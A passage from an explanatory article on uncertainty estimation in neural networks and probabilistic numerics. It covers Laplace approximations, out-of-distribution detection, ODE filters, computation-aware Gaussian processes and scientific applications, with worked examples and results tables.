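| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% (0.109) | 17.4% (1.000) | 60.7% (0.896) | 61.8% (0.876) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% (0.028) | 5.9% (0.999) | 41.5% (0.842) | 37.1% (0.842) |

The last-layer method was the best on three datasets but failed on MNIST. The researchers suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance may have been too small there, in which case the bound permits a confidence near one.

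Near the training data, the gains were small. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on house numbers, the last-layer method lowered the mean confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. Confidence on CIFAR-10 images also fell, so the ranking of images by confidence hardly changed. Calibration improved more. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 13.1 to 3.6 percentage points, matching temperature scaling.

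The last-layer method is also fast. It took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the Kronecker-factored version, which runs the whole network again for every sampled set of weights.

### Adding infinitely many features

The confidence levels off above 1/K because the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020, published at NeurIPS 2021), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig made the standard deviation grow faster.

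A finite network has a last kink, beyond which all its ReLU features are straight lines. Suppose instead that there are ReLU features max(0, x − c) with kinks at every c > 0, each with a small independent random weight. The further out x is, the more of these features are active. Adding up their contributions gives the variance

σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

This describes a Gaussian process with mean zero, so no one has to store or train infinitely many weights. The researchers mirrored it for negative x, averaged it over the input dimensions and added the resulting variance to each logit. The variance is zero at the origin, so predictions hardly change for data that are centred and scaled to lie near it.

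The mean still grows in proportion to the distance a, but the standard deviation now grows like a^1.5. Their ratio shrinks like 1/√a, and the confidence goes to 1/K for any number of classes. Adding a variance of d³ to the earlier example lowers the confidence from 0.961 to 0.58 at d = 100, and the confidence is 0.51 at d = 10,000. CCU already had such a guarantee, but for a network with a single setting of the weights.

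In a test with noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension lowered the confidence of a Kronecker-factored CIFAR-10 network from 64.5% to 29.9%. This was still well above the theoretical 10%, probably because the researchers averaged only ten random predictions. If each prediction gives nearly all its probability to a random class, the highest class probability after averaging ten of them is about 27% on average.

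The variance grows slowly near the data, so this version has little effect on OOD inputs close to the data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied the extension to the values in the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training images. They tuned the added variance on held-out real images, either alone or together with noise images. The false-positive rates below are averages over five OOD test sets.

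| Method | False positives, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 38.9% | 13.9 | 72.2% | 6.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 29.8% | 2.8 | 69.5% | 4.7 |
| With extension, tuned on real images | 29.6% | 3.6 | 65.8% | 5.7 |
| With extension, tuned on noise as well | 24.2% | 12.5 | 63.0% | 15.8 |

Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary network's in every case. The researchers call the last version's calibration slightly worse, but the increase from 2.8 to 12.5 cancels most of the Laplace approximation's gain. They explain that a single scale per layer can't give high variance to outliers and low variance to nearby training images. They recommend tuning on real images alone when calibration matters most.

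### Training Bayesian networks on OOD data

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, conceded that Bayesian networks tend to detect OOD inputs less well than the best non-Bayesian methods and have no guarantee close to the data. They suspected that training on OOD images gave the other methods their advantage.

To test this, they tried four ways of including such images in Bayesian training. The simplest adds a "none" class and labels every OOD image with it. Another interprets the outlier-exposure loss as a likelihood by including each OOD image once with every possible label. The remaining two use evenly split labels, either with one kind of likelihood for all the data or with a separate one for the OOD images. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with false positives averaged over six test sets:

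| Method | False positives | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.4% | 10.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3% | 4.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 22.8% | 13.2 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 53.6% | 7.5 |
| Diagonal Laplace with outlier-exposure likelihood | 23.3% | 8.8 |
| Diagonal Laplace with "none" class | 20.1% | 6.6 |

A deep ensemble averages several networks trained from different random starts. Without OOD images, the Laplace approximation did not improve detection. The methods in the two outlier-exposure rows use the same kind of OOD images and essentially the same loss, so comparing them shows what the Gaussian adds. With the Gaussian, detection was almost identical and the calibration error was a third lower. Most of the improvement in detection therefore comes from the OOD images, while the Gaussian mainly improves calibration and limits confidence far from the training data.

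This success weakens the method's original appeal, which was that uncertainty about the weights would be enough. Suitable OOD images may also be hard to find, and the researchers name medical analysis as a field where it is unclear how to obtain them. Training the "none" class method on artificial noise instead reduced its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 26.4%. On CIFAR-100 the rate was still 64.5%, compared with 47.4% when training on real photographs.

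### Software and the choices it leaves open

Hennig and Kristiadi helped develop Laplace Redux, a 2021 software package for PyTorch. In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi et al. (2025) describe it as comprehensive and present their own package, laplax, as a more flexible counterpart for JAX users. laplax works with products of the Hessian and a vector, so it stores the whole matrix only if the user chooses the full approximation. It also offers diagonal and low-rank approximations, but in 2025 it lacked a general built-in Kronecker-factored version.

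Users can set the prior variance by its effect on held-out predictions or by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior and requires no held-out data. Weber and colleagues compared such choices on a small network trained on noisy samples of a sine curve. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions, ranged from 0.45 to 4.36, so knowing only that a method is a Laplace approximation is little help in predicting how good its error bars will be.

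### Underfitting and the choice of parameters

The largest differences in that comparison came from how the software turned uncertain weights into predictions. With the full Hessian and the same calibration method, the linear expansion scored 0.51, while running sampled weights through the actual network scored 3.44.

A network with two weights, f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), shows why. For positive w₁, only the product w₁w₂ matters, so all the weights on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 give the same function. A Gaussian centred at (1, 1) spreads along the straight line (1 + t, 1 − t) instead of following the curve, and on this line the product is 1 − t². At t = 1 the product is zero and the network no longer fits the data. Averaging over such samples causes underfitting. In the linear expansion, the changes in w₁ and w₂ cancel exactly, so the prediction stays the same.

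The same freedom to rescale weights makes the error bars depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights the network uses. Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten leaves the function unchanged. But if only w₂ is uncertain and its prior variance σ₀² stays fixed, the prior variance of the output becomes a hundred times as large. Retuning σ₀² can correct this if all features are rescaled by the same factor, but not if the factors differ.

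Even with the linear expansion, prediction intervals can cover too little of the data. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, approximated the Hessian with at most 50 directions in a network of 2,701 weights. Their nominal 95% intervals covered about 75% of held-out data after training on 100 points and about 40% after training on 1,000. The curvature of the summed loss grows with the amount of data, so the Gaussian narrows in the directions they kept.

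They proposed using the average loss instead of the sum. Two directions were then enough to reach the intended coverage, and the intervals hardly changed when the training data grew from 50 to 1,000 points. This stability is a drawback, because more data should normally reduce uncertainty about the weights. The coverage also relies on held-out data, which they used to choose the number of directions.

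### Does a posterior detect unfamiliar inputs?

Uncertainty away from the data depends on which functions the prior allows, and Bayes' rule doesn't require it to be high. A prior chosen for convenience may allow the wrong functions. The last-layer method also shares the main weakness of feature-based detectors, because it gives two inputs with the same features the same logit mean and variance.

The poor detection might be due to an overly crude approximation, but a better one can improve calibration without improving OOD detection. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that approximations that need little computation often differ substantially from reference posteriors computed with long sampling runs. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method that samples weights instead of fitting one Gaussian. On CIFAR-10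 its calibration error was only 1.7, but its false-positive rate was 60.3%, worse than the ordinary network's 52.4%. Adding a "none" class reduced the false-positive rate to 25.0%.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard, because networks trained from different starts can reach different solutions, while a Laplace approximation covers only the area around one. The Tübingen experiments do not give a consistent ranking. In the infinite-feature paper, the tuned last-layer method had a false-positive rate of 29.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.0% for a deep ensemble. A year later, the diagonal version had a rate of 53.6%, compared with 32.3% for the ensemble. The two papers used different networks and test sets. An ensemble also has no general limit on its confidence far from the training data, since all its members may become certain of the same class.

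In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) respond to another common doubt by arguing that uncertainty about the weights still matters when there is so much training data. They measured how much the predictions of sampled or separately trained networks disagree, and found that this disagreement usually falls as a power of the dataset size but remains well above zero on common image datasets. This shows that the methods still produce some uncertainty, but doesn't establish that the amount is correct.

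Rosso and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested the Laplace approximation on the language model Phi-2. They applied it to the small set of weights that they fine-tuned, and the uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They think this is probably because the model's original training used far more data than the fine-tuning.

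## Uncertainty in computations and its use in science

The Bayesian methods described so far deal with uncertainty from limited data, but limited computation also causes uncertainty. An integral, a linear system or a well-posed differential equation has one true answer, but a computer that stops after finitely many steps usually only approximates it. Probabilistic numerics treats the true answer as unknown and the intermediate results of the computation as data about it. The algorithm then returns a probability distribution over the answer instead of a single number.

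Hennig, Osborne and Girolami argued for this approach in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015), and Hennig, Michael Osborne and Hans Kersting published a textbook on it in 2022. The probabilities express missing information rather than randomness, since an integration routine evaluates a function at only finitely many points and the exact integral depends on all of the function's values.

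Some classical algorithms are special cases. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large linear systems Ax = b, produces the same estimates as starting with a certain Gaussian prior over the inverse of A and updating it each time the algorithm multiplies A by a vector. But a family of priors gives the same estimates with different uncertainties, so matching a trusted algorithm doesn't determine how wide the error bars should be.

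### An integral from five values

Suppose an algorithm has to integrate x² from 0 to 1, where the true answer is 1/3, and may evaluate the function only at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Let the prior be Brownian motion, a continuous but jagged random path that starts at zero and whose change over an interval of length h is Gaussian with variance s²h. Given the five values, the posterior mean joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The expected integral is the area under these lines, which is the trapezoidal rule:

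0.25 · (0/2 + 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625 + 1/2) = 0.3438

Between two neighbouring points, the path may still wander above or below the line. Each interval therefore adds s²h³/12 to the variance of the integral, and with n intervals of length 1/n the standard deviation is

s / (n√12)

The most likely value of s² is the squared change divided by h, averaged over the intervals, which here is 0.328. This gives a standard deviation of 0.041, about four times the true error of 0.010.

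The mismatch grows with more points. For a fixed s, the standard deviation shrinks like 1/n, while the error is 1/(6n²). With 40 intervals, the standard deviation is 0.0041 and the error is 0.0001. Refitting s on the finer grid lowers the standard deviation to 0.0013, which is still about 13 times the error. The standard deviation is too large because functions drawn from the prior are jagged, while x² is very smooth.

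A smoother prior can instead lead to overconfidence. Hennig and colleagues integrated a smooth function using two priors, one that leads to the trapezoidal rule and one that is much smoother. With the smoother prior, the result converged faster, and the estimated error shrank at about the same rate as the real error. When they instead integrated a rough function drawn from the first prior, the trapezoidal rule was well calibrated and the smoother prior was strongly overconfident. They point out that a computer can sometimes check an assumption about smoothness, because it has the function's source code.

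### Solving a differential equation with a filter

An ordinary differential equation (ODE), x′ = f(x), gives the rate of change of a quantity as a function of its current value. An ODE filter solves it from a given starting value with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting a state and correcting the prediction with an observation. For x′ = −x with x(0) = 1, the exact answer after one time step of h = 0.1 is 0.90484.

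1. **Prior.** The filter keeps a joint Gaussian for x and x′. A simple prior lets x′ follow Brownian motion with scale σ. At the start, x = 1 and x′ = −1 without any uncertainty.
2. **Prediction.** The filter extrapolates in a straight line to x = 0.9 and x′ = −1. The variances rise to σ²h³/3 for x and σ²h for x′, with a covariance of σ²h²/2.
3. **Comparison with the equation.** At x = 0.9 the equation requires x′ = −0.9, so the prediction misses by −0.1. The filter treats the requirement that this residual be zero as an observation.
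4. **Update.** The filter raises x′ by 0.1 to −0.9. It raises x by 0.1 times the ratio of the covariance to the variance of x′, which is h/2 = 0.05. The new estimate is x = 0.905, and its variance falls to σ²h³/12.
5. **Scale calibration.** The solver estimates σ² by averaging the squared residuals, each divided by the variance it would have if σ were 1. Here σ² = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, which makes the standard deviation of x 0.0029.
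6. **Step-size control.** The solver compares its estimate of the error in this step with a tolerance. If the estimate is too large, it discards the step and tries a shorter one.

Heun's method, a classical solver, also gives 0.905 for this step. The standard deviation is about 18 times the true error of 0.00016, again because the solution is smoother than is typical under the prior. Solvers can use smoother priors by tracking more derivatives. They can also run a backward pass, called smoothing, which uses later information to correct the estimates at earlier times.

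The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of time points, as it does for classical solvers, but with the cube of the number of quantities the filter tracks. Doubling the number of equations means each step takes about eight times as much computation. This rules out the basic version for simulations with millions of variables.

The filter can also become unstable when the solution changes quickly relative to the step size. For x′ = −50x and the same step of 0.1, the procedure above returns 8.5, although the true value is 0.007. Its standard deviation of 7.2 does at least indicate that the estimate is unreliable. A version that also uses the slope of f in its update returns −0.22, which is much closer. Nonlinear equations are also difficult because their exact posterior is not Gaussian. A single Gaussian can't describe two separate outcomes, such as when a neuron fires in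 some plausible solutions but not in others.

### Why not use classical error bounds?

Numerical analysts have long had tools for estimating errors, and these can take less computation and be more accurate than probabilistic ones. In the integration example, leaving out every second point changes the trapezoidal estimate from 0.3438 to 0.375. For a smooth function, halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter, so the remaining error should be about a third of this change, or 0.0104. This is exactly right here, whereas the Brownian prior gave 0.041 from the same five values. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) acknowledges that error analyses and bounds are often available and highly developed.

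Hennig and colleagues reply that algorithms use such estimates mainly to determine when to stop or how to adjust their settings. The estimates are not probability distributions, so the next step of an analysis typically uses a single number as if it were exact. *Statistical analysis of differential equations* warns that statistical results may then be "vastly overconfident".

For example, suppose a scientist compares a simulation with the average of 100 measurements, each with an independent error of 0.1. Averaging reduces the measurement error to 0.01. If the simulation's solver has an error of about 0.03, taking more measurements won't reduce it. A scientist who ignores this error would report an uncertainty of 0.01, while combining the two independent errors gives about 0.032.

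If every step of a computation passed on a distribution, a scientist could also see which step adds the most error and spend more computing time there. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) gave general conditions under which such methods are well defined, and extended the theory to sequences of computations. The software is less developed than the theory. *ProbNum* (2021) presents a Python library of probabilistic numerical methods as an initial step towards passing uncertainty through such a sequence.

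In the 2015 paper's one experiment on passing information between computations, Hennig and colleagues solved 40 related linear problems from removing atmospheric blur in astronomical images. Starting each problem from the previous posterior mean reduced the initial residual by about a factor of ten. This shows that sharing information saves work, but they passed on only the mean, and numerical analysts already had an equivalent technique. The argument for passing on whole distributions also depends on calibration, since an error bar four times too wide can also distort the next step.

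### Gaussian processes with limited computation

In Gaussian process regression, the uncertainty of a numerical method can be passed on exactly. Predicting from n observations requires solving a linear system with an n × n matrix K̂, the covariance of the noisy observations. Solving it directly takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Users therefore approximate the solution and usually treat the result as exact.

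Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, put a Gaussian distribution on the unknown solution of the linear system and update it with every matrix-vector multiplication. Each step uses a vector that determines how much weight the observations receive. If S contains these vectors as columns, the variance of the prediction at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) · S(SᵀK̂S)⁻¹Sᵀ · k(X, x)

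where k(x, x) is the prior variance and k(x, X) contains the covariances between the function at x and at the data points. This variance is the sum of the exact posterior variance, which reflects limited data, and a second part that reflects limited computation. The algorithm can compute the sum without having to compute either part.

For example, suppose an unknown number has a prior variance of 1 and a scientist measures it twice, each time with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior variance is 1/3. If the computation has used only the first measurement, the formula gives 1/2, of which 1/3 comes from limited data and 1/6 from limited computation. A single step that uses the sum of both measurements would reach 1/3, so the choice of vectors affects how much uncertainty remains after each step.

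For fixed model settings, the variance is never smaller than that of the exact Gaussian process. Wenger and colleagues also proved that the standard deviation, with noise included, equals the largest prediction error over all functions whose norm is at most one. The norm measures how well a function fits the assumptions in the covariance function. A function with a norm of five can have an error five times as large, but users seldom know the norm. If the covariance function is badly chosen, even the exact Gaussian process can be overconfident.

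The 2022 method takes time proportional to n² per step. In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024), Wenger, Wu and colleagues let each vector cover a separate block of the data, which makes the time linear in n on parallel hardware. They also learn the vectors together with the model settings. They mainly compared this with SVGP, a widely used method that summarises the data with a smaller set of "inducing points". SVGP's uncertainty can be almost zero at an inducing point, even with no data nearby.

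On a road dataset with 391,387 training points, the new method reduced the typical prediction error from 0.277 to 0.159 and the negative log-likelihood from 0.149 to −0.291 (lower is better). Both methods took a little over two hours. On a smaller dataset of 15,642 points about bicycle use, an older inducing-point method did better, with a negative log-likelihood of −3.017 against the new method's −2.438.

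On their largest dataset, which has 1.8 million points, the researchers found that the two methods predicted almost equally well, but the new method's 95% intervals came closer to covering 95% of the test data. Such a calibration test is necessary because the guarantee assumes fixed settings, whereas in practice the method learns them. The method works only for regression with Gaussian noise, so researchers can't yet apply it to classifiers.

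### Neurons and epidemics

Models of neurons often consist of ODEs for the voltage across the cell membrane. A classical solver lets the user set an error tolerance, but the tolerance doesn't show how numerical errors affect the number or timing of the neuron's spikes. In *Probabilistic solvers enable a straight-forward exploration of numerical uncertainty in neuroscience models* (2022), Oesterle, Krämer and colleagues, including Hennig and Berens, therefore ran classical solvers repeatedly with small random disturbances.

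One version adds Gaussian noise after each step, whose standard deviation is σ times the solver's error estimate. The other randomly lengthens or shortens each step but treats the result as the solution at the planned time. The spread of the runs represents the numerical uncertainty. Unlike a single Gaussian, the runs can include solutions with different numbers of spikes.

The researchers applied these solvers to two kinds of single-neuron model and a network of three neurons, and concluded that the solvers can make simulations more reliable. Calibration depends on σ, which they set to 1 unless stated otherwise. The runs understate the uncertainty if σ is too small and are useless if it is too large. The researchers discuss the choice of σ and the additional computing time as practical limitations.

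ODE filters can also learn from measurements while solving an equation. *A Probabilistic State Space Model for Joint Inference from Differential Equations* (Schmidt, Krämer and Hennig, 2021) uses this to estimate how the contact rate changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model divides a population into susceptible, infectious, recovered and deceased people. The contact rate has its own prior and can vary over time, for example in response to government measures.

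The filter treats both the reported case counts and the requirement that the solution satisfy the equations as observations. One forward and one backward pass then give an approximate posterior for both the epidemic's course and the contact rate. Each experiment took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. A standard sampling method needed thousands of ODE solutions and took hours on a simpler version with a fixed set of parameters for the contact rate.

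Schmidt and colleagues assessed calibration on three simulated systems whose true solutions they knew. Their measure, χ², compares the squared errors with the stated variances and should be close to the number of quantities in the solution. The real contact rate cannot be checked this way because nobody observed it, although predictions of later case counts can be tested. The researchers also assumed that the recovery and death rates were known, so the error bars leave out any uncertainty about them.

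### Neural networks that replace simulations

Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary in space and time, such as heat or the flow of air. Solving them repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so researchers train neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another. For example, a neural operator can learn to predict the temperature across a region from its earlier temperatures.

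*Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (Magnani, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) adds error bars to a trained neural operator. Its method, LUNO, starts with a Gaussian over the weights, which can come from a Laplace approximation, and linearises the network in these weights. To handle functions as outputs, LUNO treats the input function and a location in the output as a single input. This gives an ordinary Gaussian process, from which users can draw complete output functions at any resolution.

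In one test, the researchers trained a model on only 25 simulated solutions of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. In another, they trained on simulations of a substance that spreads and drifts in two dimensions, then changed the physics by reversing part of the flow and adding a heat source and a heat sink. Here χ² is averaged over individual output values, so it should be close to 1. The other columns give the negative log-likelihood.

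| Method | χ², 25 solutions | Log-likelihood loss, 25 solutions | Loss, familiar physics | Loss, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the input | 0.894 | −1.87 | −2.59 | 494.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 5.597 | −0.81 | −5.31 | −1.01 |
| Laplace, sampled weights | 2.774 | −1.16 | −2.58 | 27.0 |
| Laplace, linearised (LUNO) | 1.022 | −2.08 | −2.93 | 1.16 |

With little data, LUNO was almost perfectly calibrated on this measure, while the ensemble's errors were typically 2.4 times as large as it predicted. Magnani and colleagues tuned settings on validation data, which helps methods with an adjustable scale. In the second test, the ensemble did better, both on familiar physics and after the change. The linearised Laplace approximation did better than sampled weights, as in the comparison by Weber and colleagues.

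The researchers argue that the ensemble still has a structural weakness. Ten networks can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, so the ensemble gives no probability to errors in any other direction. When they repeatedly fed predictions back in as inputs, the ensemble's uncertainty also didn't grow as fast as its errors. LUNO's error bars don't include the simulator's numerical error, because the network is trained on simulations as if they were correct.

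### A Laplace approximation in cosmology

Researchers outside Tübingen have also used Laplace approximations in science. In *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth τ*, Farhadi Khouzani, Shaw and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate τ, which measures how much free electrons have scattered the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Some of this scattering leaves small temperature changes in the light. They simulated 1,000 maps of these changes, trained an image network on 700 and kept 150 for the final test.

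They compared two versions, one that applied the Laplace approximation after training and one that used it during training to choose the model's settings. The first was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.0015 compared with 0.0021, and explained 93% of the variance in τ.

Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues measured calibration by adding up the squared errors, each divided by its predicted variance. They noted that the total should be close to 150, the number of test maps. It was 59 for the first version and 42 for the second, so the error bars were about 1.6 and 1.9 times too wide. They still suggested that the first version was well calibrated, because its predictions were within one standard deviation of the true values. With calibrated Gaussian error bars, about one prediction in three should fall outside that range.

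The prediction errors are small, but the simulated values of τ vary so little that guessing their average every time would give a typical error of only about 0.006. For comparison, the current measurement from the Planck satellite is 0.054 ± 0.007. The maps also contain no instrument noise or light from other sources. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and expect the network to need retraining for filtered maps of the real sky, so its error bars would need testing again.
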